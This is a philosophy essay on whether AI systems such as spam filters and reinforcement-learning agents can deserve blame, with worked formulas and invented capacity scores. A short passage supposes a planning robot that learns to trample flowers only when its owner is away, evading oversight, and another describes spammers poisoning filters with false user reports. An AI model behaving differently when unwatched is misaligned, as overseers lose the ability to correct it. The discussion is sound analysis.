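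These claims are compatible because a child can merit no blame at first and then come to merit it by small steps. She doesn't learn what "wrong" means on a particular day, and for a few months there may be no definite answer to whether her parents are blaming her or only training her. But Jefferson's account does have a minimum of its own, since an agent without some grasp of right and wrong is not responsible at all.

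The one-year-old is harder to exclude than the dog. She will be able to understand moral reasons one day, and hearing "no" when she hits someone probably helps her get there. If saying "no" counted as holding her responsible, she would meet Jefferson's definition. Jefferson therefore has to say that a response counts as holding someone responsible only if it appeals to the idea that the act was wrong. This is reasonable, but it means that a negative response can help to produce a moral agent without being blame.

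It is also less clear what a machine can do "in principle". No one can turn a dog into a creature that understands why stealing is wrong, but engineers might replace a program with a later version that does understand. That possibility does not make the earlier program a responsible agent under Jefferson's definition, which requires moral agency to develop through being held responsible. Here it would come from the engineers' work. The case is harder if the program changes because people's complaints help it understand what was wrong with what it did.

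## Can a view have both a minimum and degrees?

Jefferson holds that responsibility comes in degrees and also that dogs have none of it. The combination can look unstable. If a child who understands a little more is a little more responsible, it may seem that a dog, which surely understands something, must be a little responsible too. Whether this follows depends on what people mean when they say that blameworthiness comes in degrees. They could mean any of four things:

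1. The capacities that matter for blame vary by degree.
2. Among fit targets of blame, some merit more blame than others for the same act.
3. Being a fit target varies by degree, so that someone can be partly a fit target.
4. Anything with some of the relevant capacity, however little, is a fit target to a small degree.

Nearly everyone accepts that the capacities vary, including people who then draw a single line. Gogoshin treats moral agency as a scale with moral autonomy at the top, but she sets her standard for being a responsible agent well below that, and anyone who reliably keeps to social norms meets it. Sceptics about moral responsibility accept the variation too. The sceptical philosopher Gregg Caruso quotes Bruce Waller's description of the ordinary system, which counts everyone who reaches a "plateau" of minimal competence as responsible. Waller thinks that people's capacities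 differ, but that nobody ever merits blame and it is never fair to hold anyone responsible, however competent and clear-sighted they are.

Many people also think that some fit targets merit more blame than others for the same act. Fischer and Ravizza accept this, and Coates and Swenson use it to explain why Thomas is more to blame than Marcia. Coates and Swenson take no stand on whether an agent must be able to react to one sufficient reason or, as McKenna proposes, to several, because they think their account of degrees would work with either minimum. They also suspect that theories with quite different minimums, including Wallace's, could adopt a similar account. So a theorist can settle who qualifies for blame and then decide separately how much each of them merits.

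Jefferson goes further and argues that Jane, who kicked Jimmy, is only partly a responsible agent. But neither she nor Coates and Swenson accept that any system with some capacity is slightly responsible. Coates and Swenson describe their minimum as what it takes to be responsible "to any degree at all", and Jefferson excludes one-year-olds as well as dogs. Smart comes closest to accepting that view, because his theory requires only that a responsible agent be open to influence.

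Jefferson's position is consistent, because some things can partly qualify without everything qualifying a little. For example, people with better hearing can follow more of a conversation across a noisy restaurant, and some people follow about half. But someone who can only just tell that a person is talking follows none of it, even though she hears something.

The overextension objection, that a forward-looking justification makes thermostats and spam filters fit targets of blame, therefore threatens only the claim that any capacity is enough. Someone might say that a thermostat has a trace of flexibility because it does better after its owner adjusts it. That is awkward for a theory on which every trace of capacity brings a trace of blameworthiness, but Jefferson can grant the trace and say that blame starts at a much higher level of capacity. A theorist could also set the minimum low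 enough to include the thermostat, but that would amount to claiming that any capacity is enough.

### From capacity scores to blame

Formulas make the differences easier to see. Suppose a single number *c*, between 0 and 1, measures a system's capacities, and *t* is the minimum value of *c* for blameworthiness. Let *w* be the blame an act would merit if a fully capable agent did it without an excuse, so *w* is larger for robbing a shop than for stranding a friend at the airport.

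| View | Blame if *c* is below *t* | Blame if *c* is *t* or more |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, then flat | 0 | *w* |
| Minimum, then rising | 0 | *w* × *c* |
| Rising from zero | *w* × *c* | *w* × *c* |

If *w* is 10 and *t* is 0.5, a system with a score of 0.4 merits no blame on either view with a minimum, but 4 units of blame on the view that rises from zero. A system with a score of 0.6 merits 10 units on the flat view and 6 on the other two. On the flat view, blame can still vary with the seriousness of the wrong and with excuses, but greater capacities don't make an agent well above the minimum merit more blame than one just above it.

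A view with both a minimum and degrees gives the same answers above the minimum as a view on which blameworthiness rises from zero. Someone who has thought only about adults may not know which view she holds, because the two differ only in cases like those of toddlers, dogs and machines.

Coates and Swenson's view has a minimum and degrees above it, and so does Jefferson's, if *c* stands for how well someone responds to moral reasons. Gogoshin's standard for responsible agency has a minimum but no degrees above it. Fischer and Ravizza treat being responsible the same way, but not blame. On their view, how much blame someone merits could depend on her motives or on how much the act harmed someone else, and need not depend on her capacities at all.

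### Four invented systems

A single score for capacities hides a decision about how to combine flexibility, norm representation and reason sensitivity. The four systems in the next table and their scores are invented.

| System | Flexibility | Norm representation | Reason sensitivity | Average | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.006 | 0.1 |
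| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.315 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.9 |

Averaging and multiplying both put the systems in the order A, B, C, D, but they give very different distances between them. For the same act, B merits nearly a third as much blame as D if blame is proportional to the average, and less than a hundredth as much if it is proportional to the product.

The average and the product also give different results for A, which adapts a little but represents no norms and responds to no reasons. On the average, A merits a tenth of the full blame, which is the result the overextension objection targets. On the product, it merits none, because it scores zero on two of the capacities. So a view on which blame rises from zero can exempt A without any cut-off, as long as each capacity is necessary for blame.

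Suppose that engineers make A as flexible as possible and change nothing else. Its average rises to 0.33 and overtakes B's, but it still cannot tell a sound complaint from a baseless one, and its product is still zero. The product seems clearly better here. A system that adapts to every complaint without weighing its merits is like a neighbour who turns his music down whenever anyone bangs on the wall. Making him more compliant wouldn't make him more to blame for the noise.

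A threshold theorist can require a minimum on every score, which amounts to checking only the lowest one. With a cut-off of 0.6, only D qualifies. With a cut-off of 0.5, so does C, whose reason sensitivity is exactly 0.5. On the flat view, this small change takes C from meriting no blame to meriting as much as D. If the cut-off applied to the average instead, C would qualify at either figure, because its flexibility would make up for its weaker reason sensitivity.

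The choice between a minimum and degrees may matter less than whether one capacity can make up for the lack of another. A waiter with a good memory may be as useful as one who writes everything down, but a translator who knows no English cannot translate a French novel into it, however good her French is. Theories of blame that set a minimum mostly don't let one capacity make up for another. Fischer and Ravizza, for example, require that an agent recognise reasons and be able to react to at least one, and recognising more reasons doesn't make up for being unable to react to any. Coates and Swenson's account of degrees leaves open whether it could, because it doesn't say how much weight each capacity has.

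Flexibility does not seem able to replace the other capacities, but it is less clear whether norm representation and reason sensitivity can replace each other. Imagine a guest who has never heard of taking off one's shoes indoors, but who stops walking on the carpet in her muddy boots as soon as her host explains how long it took to clean. If she had carried on after the explanation, her host could fairly have blamed her. This suggests that a good grasp of reasons can make up for knowing few rules. Knowing the rules seems less likely to make up for a poor grasp of reasons, because someone who knew every rule of the house but could never see why any of them mattered would lack much of what a reproach appeals to.

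Averaging the scores also assumes that an extra 0.1 of flexibility is worth as much as an extra 0.1 of reason sensitivity, and nobody has a way of establishing that. Multiplying the scores assumes less, because doubling every flexibility score would double every product and keep the order the same, while the order of the averages might change. Setting a minimum for every score requires no comparison between scales, but somebody has to choose the minimums.

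### Is every line arbitrary?

If the cut-off is 0.5, C qualifies, but an otherwise identical system with a reason sensitivity of 0.49 does not. A natural objection is that a difference of 0.01 cannot be that important. More generally, the objection is that if what matters for blame comes in degrees, being a fit target for blame should too.

Utilitarians have had the same argument about right and wrong. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, points out that on their theory an act's rightness depends on how much good it does compared with the alternatives, which is naturally a matter of degree. He asks why rightness isn't a matter of degree too, and concludes that utilitarians should evaluate acts only in terms that admit of degrees. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, replies that an absolute like "wrong" can legitimately be derived from a property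 that comes in degrees, and that Norcross has not shown that every choice of threshold must be arbitrary. Lawlor's reply means that a threshold theorist of blame isn't making a logical mistake, but it doesn't give her a reason to draw the line in one place rather than another.

The political philosopher John Rawls faced a similar difficulty in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that people are owed equal justice because they have certain capacities, such as a sense of justice, yet some people have more of these capacities than others. He answered that the basis of equality is a range property, the property of falling within a certain range. In his example, the points inside a circle are at different distances from its centre, but all of them are equally inside it. Similarly, everyone whose capacities reach the minimum is equally a "moral person", and Rawls thought that this was enough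 for equal justice.

A range property shows that an all-or-nothing status can rest on capacities that vary. Carter (2021) defends range properties in *Basic Equality Revisited*, and stresses that we can attend only to whether someone falls within the range without denying that the underlying capacities come in degrees.

Critics reply that Rawls gives no reason for ignoring the degrees. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, asks why differences in capacity should count below the line but not above it. Rawls and the philosopher Thomas Christiano suggested that differences above the line are like differences in natural talent, which come down to luck and shouldn't affect anyone's status. Floris answers that reaching the line is also luck, since an infant with a severe cognitive disability who never develops the capacities has done nothing to deserve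 falling short. Christiano (2014) ended a paper on the subject with a choice between accepting that differences in rational capacity bring some differences in status and treating those differences, above a threshold, like differences in talent.

The appeal to luck is even less convincing when applied to blame. Alexandra, the 14-year-old who robbed a shop, did not choose to have less experience of moral questions than Davis, who is 37, but most people still think she is less to blame. If unchosen differences in capacity should not affect blame above the threshold, she should deserve exactly as much as he does.

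But someone who thinks that blame has both a minimum and degrees doesn't need Rawls's argument from luck, because she thinks capacities still matter above the minimum. On her view, they determine who is a fit target for blame and help determine how much blame each fit target merits. Similarly, points can be equally inside a circle and still be at different distances from its centre. She does have to explain why an agent with a little capacity merits no blame at all, when above the minimum more capacity means more blame.

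### What the line is for

Her best answer starts with what blame is for. Andersson defends Rawls similarly in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*. He points out that Rawls was only trying to explain equality in distributive justice, which Rawls thought of as the fair terms of cooperation. Since the question is how to share the benefits and burdens of cooperating, it is reasonable to ask who can cooperate. Cooperating requires the ability to understand and keep to shared standards, so the sense of justice was a sensible place to draw the line.

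One can ask the same thing about blame. A rebuke has no point as a rebuke unless the person can grasp that someone is objecting to what she did, and that the objection could be a reason to have acted differently. People can still train or restrain someone who can't grasp this, but they wouldn't be blaming her, just as someone who cannot make out the words of a conversation isn't following it at all. Jefferson excludes dogs for this sort of reason, which doesn't depend on choosing a numerical cutoff.

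This reply works well for a theory like Jefferson's, on which blame appeals to the wrongness of the act. It works less well for Gogoshin, who thinks that blame works by stinging, because many creatures can feel a sting without understanding an objection. The reply also doesn't settle how much understanding meets the minimum, a question Andersson sets aside in his own case.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that people may simply draw the line for moral responsibility. In his review of Waller's *Against Moral Responsibility*, he compares it with baseball, where a hit that travels 350 feet is a home run and one that travels 348 feet is only a fly ball. Nature contains no such boundary, but the rule is still fair because the players have agreed to it and can keep revising it. Dennett thinks it can likewise be a real fact, though a political one, that Jan is responsible and Fran is not.

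According to a reply in *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"*, Dennett uses games to defend counting nearly everyone as a moral agent, while Waller uses them to show that traditional desert is unfair. On this account, society can hold people responsible to keep them in line without supposing that the unlucky deserve what happens to them. That seems right about the home run. The rule settles how many runs the team gets, but nobody thinks the man who hit the ball 348 feet deserves to be thought a worse hitter.

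Dennett's comparison also depends on the players having a say in the rules. Children, animals and machines are the ones near the line for blame, and they had little or no part in deciding where it goes. An agreement among adults can be a good reason for them to accept a rule about one another, but it is a much weaker reason to say that a creature that was never asked does or doesn't deserve resentment.

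### A blurred edge

A threshold theorist doesn't have to defend a sharp line. Day turns into night gradually, with no exact second at which it happens, but noon is still day and midnight is still night. If no step of 0.01, such as the one from 0.50 to 0.49, could change whether a system is a fit target for blame, then a system at zero would be a fit target because one at 0.90 is. The same argument would show that midnight is day, so something is wrong with it, whatever the mistake is.

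The view that blameworthiness has a vague minimum is easy to confuse with the view that it rises by degrees from zero. If a three-year-old bites her brother, there may be no definite answer on the first view to whether she merits blame, while on the second she definitely merits a little. Her parents might respond the same way on either view, with a serious face and a short explanation. The views also differ over the dog and the thermostat. With a vague minimum, they still definitely merit no blame, just as midnight is definitely not day, but the graded view may imply that they merit a very small amount.

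Vagueness also does not make the jump at the minimum any smaller. In the formula for a minimum followed by a rise, blame goes from 0 to half of *w* when *c* reaches a cut-off of 0.5. One can remove the jump by measuring how far a system is above the minimum:

blame = *w* × (*c* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), if *c* is at least *t*, and 0 otherwise.

With *w* at 10 and *t* at 0.5, a score of 0.51 now merits 0.2 instead of 5.1, a score of 0.9 merits 8, and a perfect score merits the full 10. A mistake about exactly where the minimum lies no longer matters much, because systems just above it merit almost no blame. This seems to be the best form of the mixed view, and it fits Jefferson's description of how children come to merit blame. On the flat view, crossing the minimum always takes a system from no blame to full blame.

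Blame may also be unable to track small differences in capacities. *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility* (Carty 2025) discusses theories on which people are responsible because they are appropriate targets of attitudes such as resentment. These theories face a problem if people can be partly responsible while the attitudes are too coarse to register small differences between them. On the product, B merits about eight thousandths of the blame D would merit, and nobody can adjust their resentment that finely. Someone who thinks that blame rises from zero could say that B merits blame too small for anyone to feel, but in practice she would treat B as though it were below a minimum.

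The difference could reappear if B repeated the offence many times. Suppose the blame merited by separate acts adds up. On the product view, B would merit slightly more blame after 122 offences than D merits after one. On a view that puts B below the minimum, B would merit no blame even after a million offences, because each one adds zero. The second answer seems more plausible. If B cannot understand what was wrong with the first offence, repeating it gives people a better reason to stop B, but it is hard to see how it could give them a better reason to resent B.

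### Three kinds of responsibility

Something can also be partly responsible by being responsible in one sense but not another. The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes attributability, answerability and accountability, and Gogoshin reports that Daniel Tigard has applied this distinction to machines.

Suppose a man sells his late mother's piano without asking his sister, who learned to play on it. The sale is attributable to him if it reflects his character, for example by showing that he is greedy. He is answerable for it if it reflects his judgement about what mattered. His sister can then ask why he thought the money was more important, and he can defend that judgement or give it up. He is accountable for it if he is capable of regard for other people. She can then resent him for showing her too little and expect him to make amends.

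Someone can be responsible in one of these three ways without being responsible in the others. Jefferson's psychopaths, if they really are blind to moral considerations, can still be callous, so their cruelty is attributable to them. She denies that they are accountable, and accountability is the sense that interests her because it concerns what people have a right to expect of one another. Shoemaker and Tigard would not need to settle whether such a person is "responsible", since he is in one sense and isn't in another. Tigard likewise concludes that an artificial agent can be responsible in one way if it has the feature that kind requires, even if it lacks the features the other kinds require.

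The invented scores cover how well a system adapts, whether it represents norms and whether it responds to reasons, but none of them directly measures regard for others. D could score 0.9 on everything, accept every sound complaint and correct itself each time without caring about the person who complained. On Shoemaker's account, D might then be answerable without being accountable. Anyone who thinks resentment is a response to indifference or contempt has a reason to require more than these three capacities, however high the scores.

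Gogoshin objects that this account credits people with more insight into one another's character, judgements and regard for others than they have. The earlier case of the stranger who takes your coat by mistake counts against this objection. She also notes that on Tigard's view people who lack one of the features might have only a restricted place in the moral community, while on hers anyone who behaves well enough is a full member. That is a problem for his view if membership protects people, but it matters less if the question is only what someone may be resented for.

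Even after we separate the kinds, we can ask of each whether it has a minimum or comes in degrees. Answerability seems to come in degrees, since people can be better or worse at explaining and revising what they thought was important. It probably has a minimum too. A three-year-old who says "because" when you ask her why she bit her brother may not have made a judgement that she could defend, even poorly. Regard for others also varies, but a person who could never take any interest in how his actions affected anyone else would not be accountable at all, because it would be a mistake to expect regard from him.

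Different forms of blame may therefore have different targets. It is appropriate to rebuke someone and ask for an explanation if they are answerable, and to resent them if they are accountable. A system that could give and revise its reasons but had no regard for anyone might deserve the rebuke for what it did without deserving resentment.

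## Does a spam filter deserve any blame?

A simple spam filter does so little that one can follow every step from a complaint to the change it produces. Early e-mail programs let users write rules, such as one to block any message containing "free money". In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) objected that such rules are tedious to write and go out of date as junk mail changes. They instead trained a filter on messages that people had sorted into junk and legitimate mail.

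### How a filter learns from counts

The filter counts how many messages in each pile contain each word. It can count other features in the same way, such as whether a message came from a university address (junk mail almost never did) or arrived at night (most junk mail did). When a new message comes in, the filter uses its features to calculate the probability that it is junk. To keep the arithmetic easy, it treats the features as independent, although in real language they aren't ("free" and "money" often go together). Sahami and colleagues had it block a message only if the probability was above 99.9%, because losing a legitimate message is much worse than seeing a piece of junk.

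In their last test, they trained the filter on 2,593 messages from one person's mail and tried it on the 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and wrongly blocked three of the 177 legitimate ones. One of those three was a piece of junk mail that somebody had forwarded under the words "Check out this spam". Any reader could see why the forwarded message wasn't junk, but nearly all the words the filter counted were the spammer's.

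The programmer Paul Graham (2002) made the feedback even simpler in *A Plan for Spam*. He proposed giving each user two delete buttons, one for spam and one for everything else, so that deleting a message also classified it. His filter adapted well. He received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so "Lisp" came to work like a password for getting past the filter. The code for bright red text turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. Large mail services now use more elaborate methods, and Sims (2025), in *Google denies Gmail reads your emails and attachments to train AI*, dates the arrival of AI in Gmail's spam blocker to late 2023.

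Suppose that a filter classifies messages only by whether they contain the word "invoice". It has counted 100 spam messages, 40 of which contain the word, and 100 legitimate messages, 10 of which do. A new message containing the word scores 40/(40 + 10) = 0.8, which is above the cut-off of 0.7, so the filter blocks it. Users then find 30 real invoices in their junk folders and report them as legitimate. This raises the count of legitimate messages with the word to 40, so the score falls to 40/(40 + 40) = 0.5 and the next invoice gets through. Eight reports would have been enough, since 40/(40 + 18) is just under 0.7.

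A fuller filter combines the scores of several words. If the message also contains "rehearsal", which scores 0.1 on its own, the combined score is (0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.31, and the filter delivers the message. Graham combined the fifteen most telling words in each message this way.

### What the thirty reports did

The reports did what forward-looking theorists want blame to do. People responded negatively to a failure, and the filter stopped failing in that way. But the filter only counted the reports. If a gang sent out fake invoices and used 30 of its own accounts to report them as legitimate, the score would fall to 0.5 just as before, and the next fake invoice would get through.

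Some spammers try to get their own messages marked as legitimate. Scarrow (2010), in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, describes a lawsuit in which Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. According to Virus Bulletin (2010), an associate of the main defendant had cited users moving these messages to their inboxes as evidence that the messages weren't spam. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from other people's accounts. The researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers might have taken over.

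Honest users also make mistakes. In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) note that filters had performed almost perfectly in evaluations with accurate training labels, but real users' labels are often mistaken, inconsistent or malicious. They found that such feedback can harm or even break filters.

People fall for false complaints too. A bookkeeper who hears from 30 colleagues that she has been throwing away genuine invoices may start passing them on, even if all 30 are lying. So a system can be sensitive to reasons even if false reports change its behaviour. But if the bookkeeper opened one of these invoices and found a demand for payment for a boat that nobody had ordered, she would stop believing the complaints. The filter also had the text of the fake invoices, but the text made no difference to how much each report counted. The right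 way to use false reports as a test therefore seems to be to give a system evidence that the complaint is baseless and see whether that evidence weakens the complaint's effect.

*Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes a system that tracks each user's past spam reports and relies on the trustworthy users. Suppose our filter did this and counted each report from the gang's accounts as a tenth of a report. The 30 false reports would then add only 3 to the count, the score would be 40/(40 + 13), or about 0.75, and the filter would keep blocking fake invoices. Thirty reports from users with good records would still lower the score to 0.5.

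This is a real improvement, but it responds to who is complaining and not to whether the complaint is right. A correct report from a distrusted account would count for as little as a false one, and a trusted user's report would count just as much if she had pressed the wrong button. People also rely on reputation, but they can consider other evidence too. A teacher is quicker to believe a pupil who usually tells the truth, but if a pupil known for lying comes in with a bleeding knee and says that someone pushed him over, she can look at his knee when deciding whether to believe him.

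### Scoring the filter

The filter has some flexibility, since it learns new words quickly and adjusts to each user's mail. But it can only block or deliver a message, and only new counts can change which it does. The cook who heard that his soup was too salty also used less salt in the stew, but the reports about invoices don't make the one-word filter more careful with receipts. A fuller filter would be more careful with them only to the extent that receipts and invoices share words. A score of 0.1 for flexibility seems about right, though nothing below depends on the exact figure.

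The filter contains only numbers, not a representation of a rule against withholding people's mail, even if its designers chose those numbers with that concern in mind. Sahami and colleagues chose their cut-off partly for this reason, and Graham counted every appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice to avoid the same harm. With his formula, "invoice" would have started at 40/(40 + 20), or 0.67, and our filter would have delivered the message. The guest who knew the household's rule about shoes could notice that she had broken it, but nothing in the filter marks a withheld invoice as a mistake. Any real invoices that nobody has reported therefore stay in the junk folder when the score for "invoice" falls to 0.5.

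Graham defines spam as unsolicited automated e-mail, so a neighbour who heard that he wanted an old Raleigh bicycle and wrote to offer him one would not be sending spam. Someone who understood this definition could apply it to a kind of message she had never seen. Graham's filter has only words and their counts, so it scores zero for norm representation. It would judge the neighbour's offer by how often words such as "offer" and "price" had appeared in junk mail.

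The filter does better than Eric on reason sensitivity in one way. Eric objected to paying $1,000 for a ticket but not $1,001, whereas a filter that blocks a message at 0.8 also blocks messages at 0.85 and 0.95, so it responds consistently to stronger evidence that a message is junk. But it doesn't respond to reasons for taking more care. If the message is a final demand from the electricity company, and the recipient will be without heating if she misses it, that is a strong reason to take more care, but it has no effect on what the filter does. Since the filter also ignores the merits of complaints, its reason sensitivity is zero too.

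Each threshold view gives at least one reason to exempt the spam filter from blame. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, the filter arguably reacts well enough, because the same process would have delivered a message with a lower score. But it fails their other conditions because it recognises no moral reasons and has no view of itself as a fair target of blame. It has neither of the moral powers that Wallace requires and makes none of the normative judgements that List requires. It is probably not even an agent in List's minimal sense, since nothing in it works as a goal.

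The filter comes closest to meeting Gogoshin's standard of reliable conformity to social norms. Sahami and colleagues' filter delivered 174 of 177 legitimate messages, which would be a respectable record for a person sorting mail. But the filter conforms to only one norm, and it can neither keep nor break most of the norms of any social environment, so it probably fails the standard. If one norm were enough, the standard would have an odd result. A filter that spammers had corrupted so thoroughly that it stopped sorting mail reliably would no longer meet the standard, so it would become exempt from blame just when it started doing real damage.

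The two graded views disagree. If every capacity is necessary, the filter merits no blame because it scores zero on two of them. If only flexibility counts, it merits a tenth of the blame a fully capable person would merit for withholding the same invoice.

That second verdict has the strange consequence that a filter can be less to blame because it is harder to correct. Suppose another filter has counted ten times as much mail in the same proportions, so that "invoice" again starts at 0.8. Thirty reports lower its score only to 400/(400 + 130), or about 0.75, so it goes on blocking real invoices. It would take 72 reports to make it stop, where the first filter needed eight. This filter is less flexible than the first, so on this view it is less to blame for blocking the next invoice, although it has had the same 30 complaints. Jefferson's remark that children are easier to influence than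 adults, but not more responsible, applies to filters too.

### Why not admit a very small amount of blame?

Someone who thinks flexibility alone is enough for some blame can accept all this and see no harm in it. A tenth of the blame for a lost invoice is very little, and if she assigns it to the filter, she doesn't have to say where blame starts.

One problem is that filters make many decisions, and small amounts of blame may add up, as they did for the invented system B. If they do, a filter that has wrongly blocked 1,000 messages would merit as much blame as a postman who has deliberately withheld 100 letters. She could deny that blame adds up, but a postman who withholds 100 letters surely merits more blame than one who withholds one, so she would have to explain why filters are different.

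A more basic question is what the small amount of blame would consist in. Pressing "not spam" isn't enough, because it only corrects the filter, like turning the dial on a thermostat. A rebuke would have no effect unless somebody typed it into a message, and then the filter would count its words. People do swear at their computers, and some feel something very like resentment. But they usually feel silly afterwards because any anger at a computer seems misplaced, not because they think they were too angry.

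Withdrawal of trust is the best candidate for a kind of blame that a spam filter could deserve. After missing an invoice, you might check the junk folder every morning for a month, which is a negative response to what the filter did. But people also stop trusting a ladder after a rung breaks, and nobody thinks the ladder deserves this in the way a careless friend would. Excuses show the difference. If you learn that the filter hid your invoice because spammers had corrupted it with false reports, you will check the junk folder just as carefully as before, perhaps more so. If a colleague had withheld the invoice because someone had deceived him, you might still double-check his work for a while, but you would have much less reason to hold it against him. The excuse makes no such difference with the filter, because the extra checking was your whole response to it.

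A defender of slight blame could appeal to what blame does for people. Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming AI systems can make sense even when it doesn't change them, because people can use blame to protest that somebody deserved better treatment, show one another which norms they are committed to, and start a conversation about what went wrong. Their example is a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. The argument could extend to a spam filter that keeps losing job applications written in imperfect English. Staff who complained about the filter would be standing up for the applicants, whether or not the complaints changed it.

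But Altehenger and Menges distinguish whether blaming a system makes sense from whether the system is blameworthy, and these benefits bear only on the first question. They also don't support a view on which blame rises with flexibility. Suppose a fixed list of forbidden words had made the applications disappear. The staff would have just as much to protest about, and their protest would help the applicants just as much, although the list has no flexibility.

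People with a serious moral complaint about a filter usually take it to a person or a company. Microsoft sued the people it accused of sending the false reports. In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, cited reports that Gmail's filters routinely blocked messages from Republican senders but not similar ones from Democrats. Google denied any political bias, according to Outlook Business' *FTC Chairman Accuses Gmail of “Partisan Filtering,” puts Google on Notice*. Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) reports that experts who track spam had another explanation. They said the Republican fundraising platform WinRed had come to send its e-mail in a much more spam-like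 way than its Democratic counterpart. The filter would have blocked the same messages under either explanation, and the dispute was about whether Google had done anything wrong.

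## Does a reinforcement-learning agent deserve blame?

A user who clicks "not spam" gives the filter the right answer for that message. A reinforcement-learning agent receives only a number after each act and must learn by trial and error which acts bring high numbers. It is more like a person who gets a frown, which shows that something went badly but not what would have been better. Developers also use rewards to train language models, but it is easier to see what a penalty changes in a simpler learner.

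### What a rebuke does to the numbers

Many of these agents keep an estimated value for each act in each situation, and correct it after every try:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discounted value of what follows − old value)

An act's value is the total reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards discounted so that they count for less than immediate ones. The error is the gap between the agent's old estimate of that value and what has just happened. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes each time.

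Suppose a delivery robot can reach a front door by crossing a flowerbed, which it values at 0.6 because it is quick, or by taking the path, which it values at 0.3. Each delivery ends at the door, so the term for future value is zero. The learning rate is 0.5. The robot crosses the flowerbed and the owner shouts at it. Its programmers have coded a rebuke as a reward of −1, so the new value of crossing is 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.6) = −0.2, and the robot switches to the path. Like most learners of this kind, it still occasionally tries the option it values less. Suppose it crosses the flowerbed twice more, and nobody objects.

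| What happens | Reward | Value of crossing | Value of the path | Usual choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuke | | 0.6 | 0.3 | Flowerbed |
| The robot crosses and the owner shouts | −1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Path |
| First exploratory crossing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Path |
| Second exploratory crossing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Flowerbed |

If the robot explores on one delivery in ten, it will take about twenty deliveries, on average, to go back to trampling the flowers.

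The update's term for future value matters when a rebuke comes late. Suppose the owner scolds the robot only after it has crossed the flowerbed and rung the bell, so that the value of ringing the bell falls from 0 to −0.5. The next time the robot crosses, it gets the usual 0.6 for being quick, but the update now includes the bell's negative value. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, the value of crossing drops from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.9 × −0.5 − 0.6) = 0.375. The penalty has started to lower the value of crossing, but it has also lowered the value of ringing the bell, whereas a child scolded at the door for flattening the tulips would know that the scolding was not about the bell. If the robot keeps no record of how it reached the door, taking the path will lose value too, because it leads to the same bell.

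### Wrong, or only expensive?

This robot does not seem to learn that crossing was wrong. When it crosses and nobody objects, its prediction is −0.2 and it gets 0.6, so the error is +0.8 and the lapse counts as a success. By contrast, the guest who finds herself on the carpet in her boots thinks she has made a mistake, whether or not her host is in the room.

The robot also can't distinguish a sound complaint from a baseless one. If the owner doesn't mind and the shouting comes from a neighbour who dislikes robots, the value still drops to −0.2. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways in which blame could change a machine. A human supervisor could assess the complaints and reprogram the machine if they seem justified, or the machine could learn from the complaints directly. In the first case, the supervisor, not the robot, weighs the neighbour's complaint.

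A lack of objection can be a reason to think that an action is acceptable. If you cross a garden twice and the owner waves, you may conclude that she no longer minds. You would reconsider if you learned that she had been on holiday and the person waving was her lodger, whereas the robot's estimate rises to 0.4 either way.

Gogoshin, who thinks that people's blame also works by conditioning, writes that the principle of conditioning is that the trained behaviour remains after the reinforcement has gone. She adds that people are in this sense "programming one another". Whether trained behaviour lasts in a reinforcement-learning agent depends on the agent's settings. The delivery robot's training wears off because it keeps exploring and learning. If it never explored, one rebuke would keep it off the flowerbed for good. Engineers can also freeze an agent after training, so that its values no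 longer change. In both cases the good behaviour lasts only because the robot can't learn that, with the rebukes gone, misbehaving would bring more reward.

### Values, plans and rules

So far the robot has stored only a value for each act, and a value of −0.2 represents expected reward, not a standard. Other agents store a model of their world and use it to plan. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes one such algorithm, R-Max, which keeps one table of what follows each act and another of the reward in each situation. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the most rewarding sequence of acts.

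A planning robot could learn that the owner's car is in the drive when she is at home, and that she shouts when she sees the robot on the flowers. It could then work out, without trying it first, that it should cross them when the drive is empty. It understands the rebuke much better than the first robot does, and it uses that understanding to avoid being caught. It represents a fact about the owner. Drivers who slow down only for speed cameras act on the same sort of fact, though most of them also know that they are breaking the speed limit.

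Designers can instead give an agent an explicit constraint. The crudest method is to remove crossing flowerbeds from its list of possible acts, which blocks the act without representing a rule. A better method, and a simple form of norm representation, is to store the rule "keep off flowerbeds" and have the robot check its plans and position against it. If a dog knocks this robot on to the flowers, the robot registers a breach and takes the shortest way off, although nobody has penalised it. It still does not represent the rule's purpose, so it would also stay off the flowers if a child were lying hurt among them.

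According to *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents*, much work on moral machines assumes that good and evil are just further goals, which designers can express as a separate reward function or fold into one overall reward. Folding them in lets a large enough reward outweigh the penalty for breaking a norm. If a bonus for speed raises the reward for crossing to 2, a robot that expects a penalty of 1 every time still nets 1 for crossing and only 0.3 for taking the path, so it crosses. The robot with the stored rule would stay on the path however large the bonus was, so only that design represents a norm.

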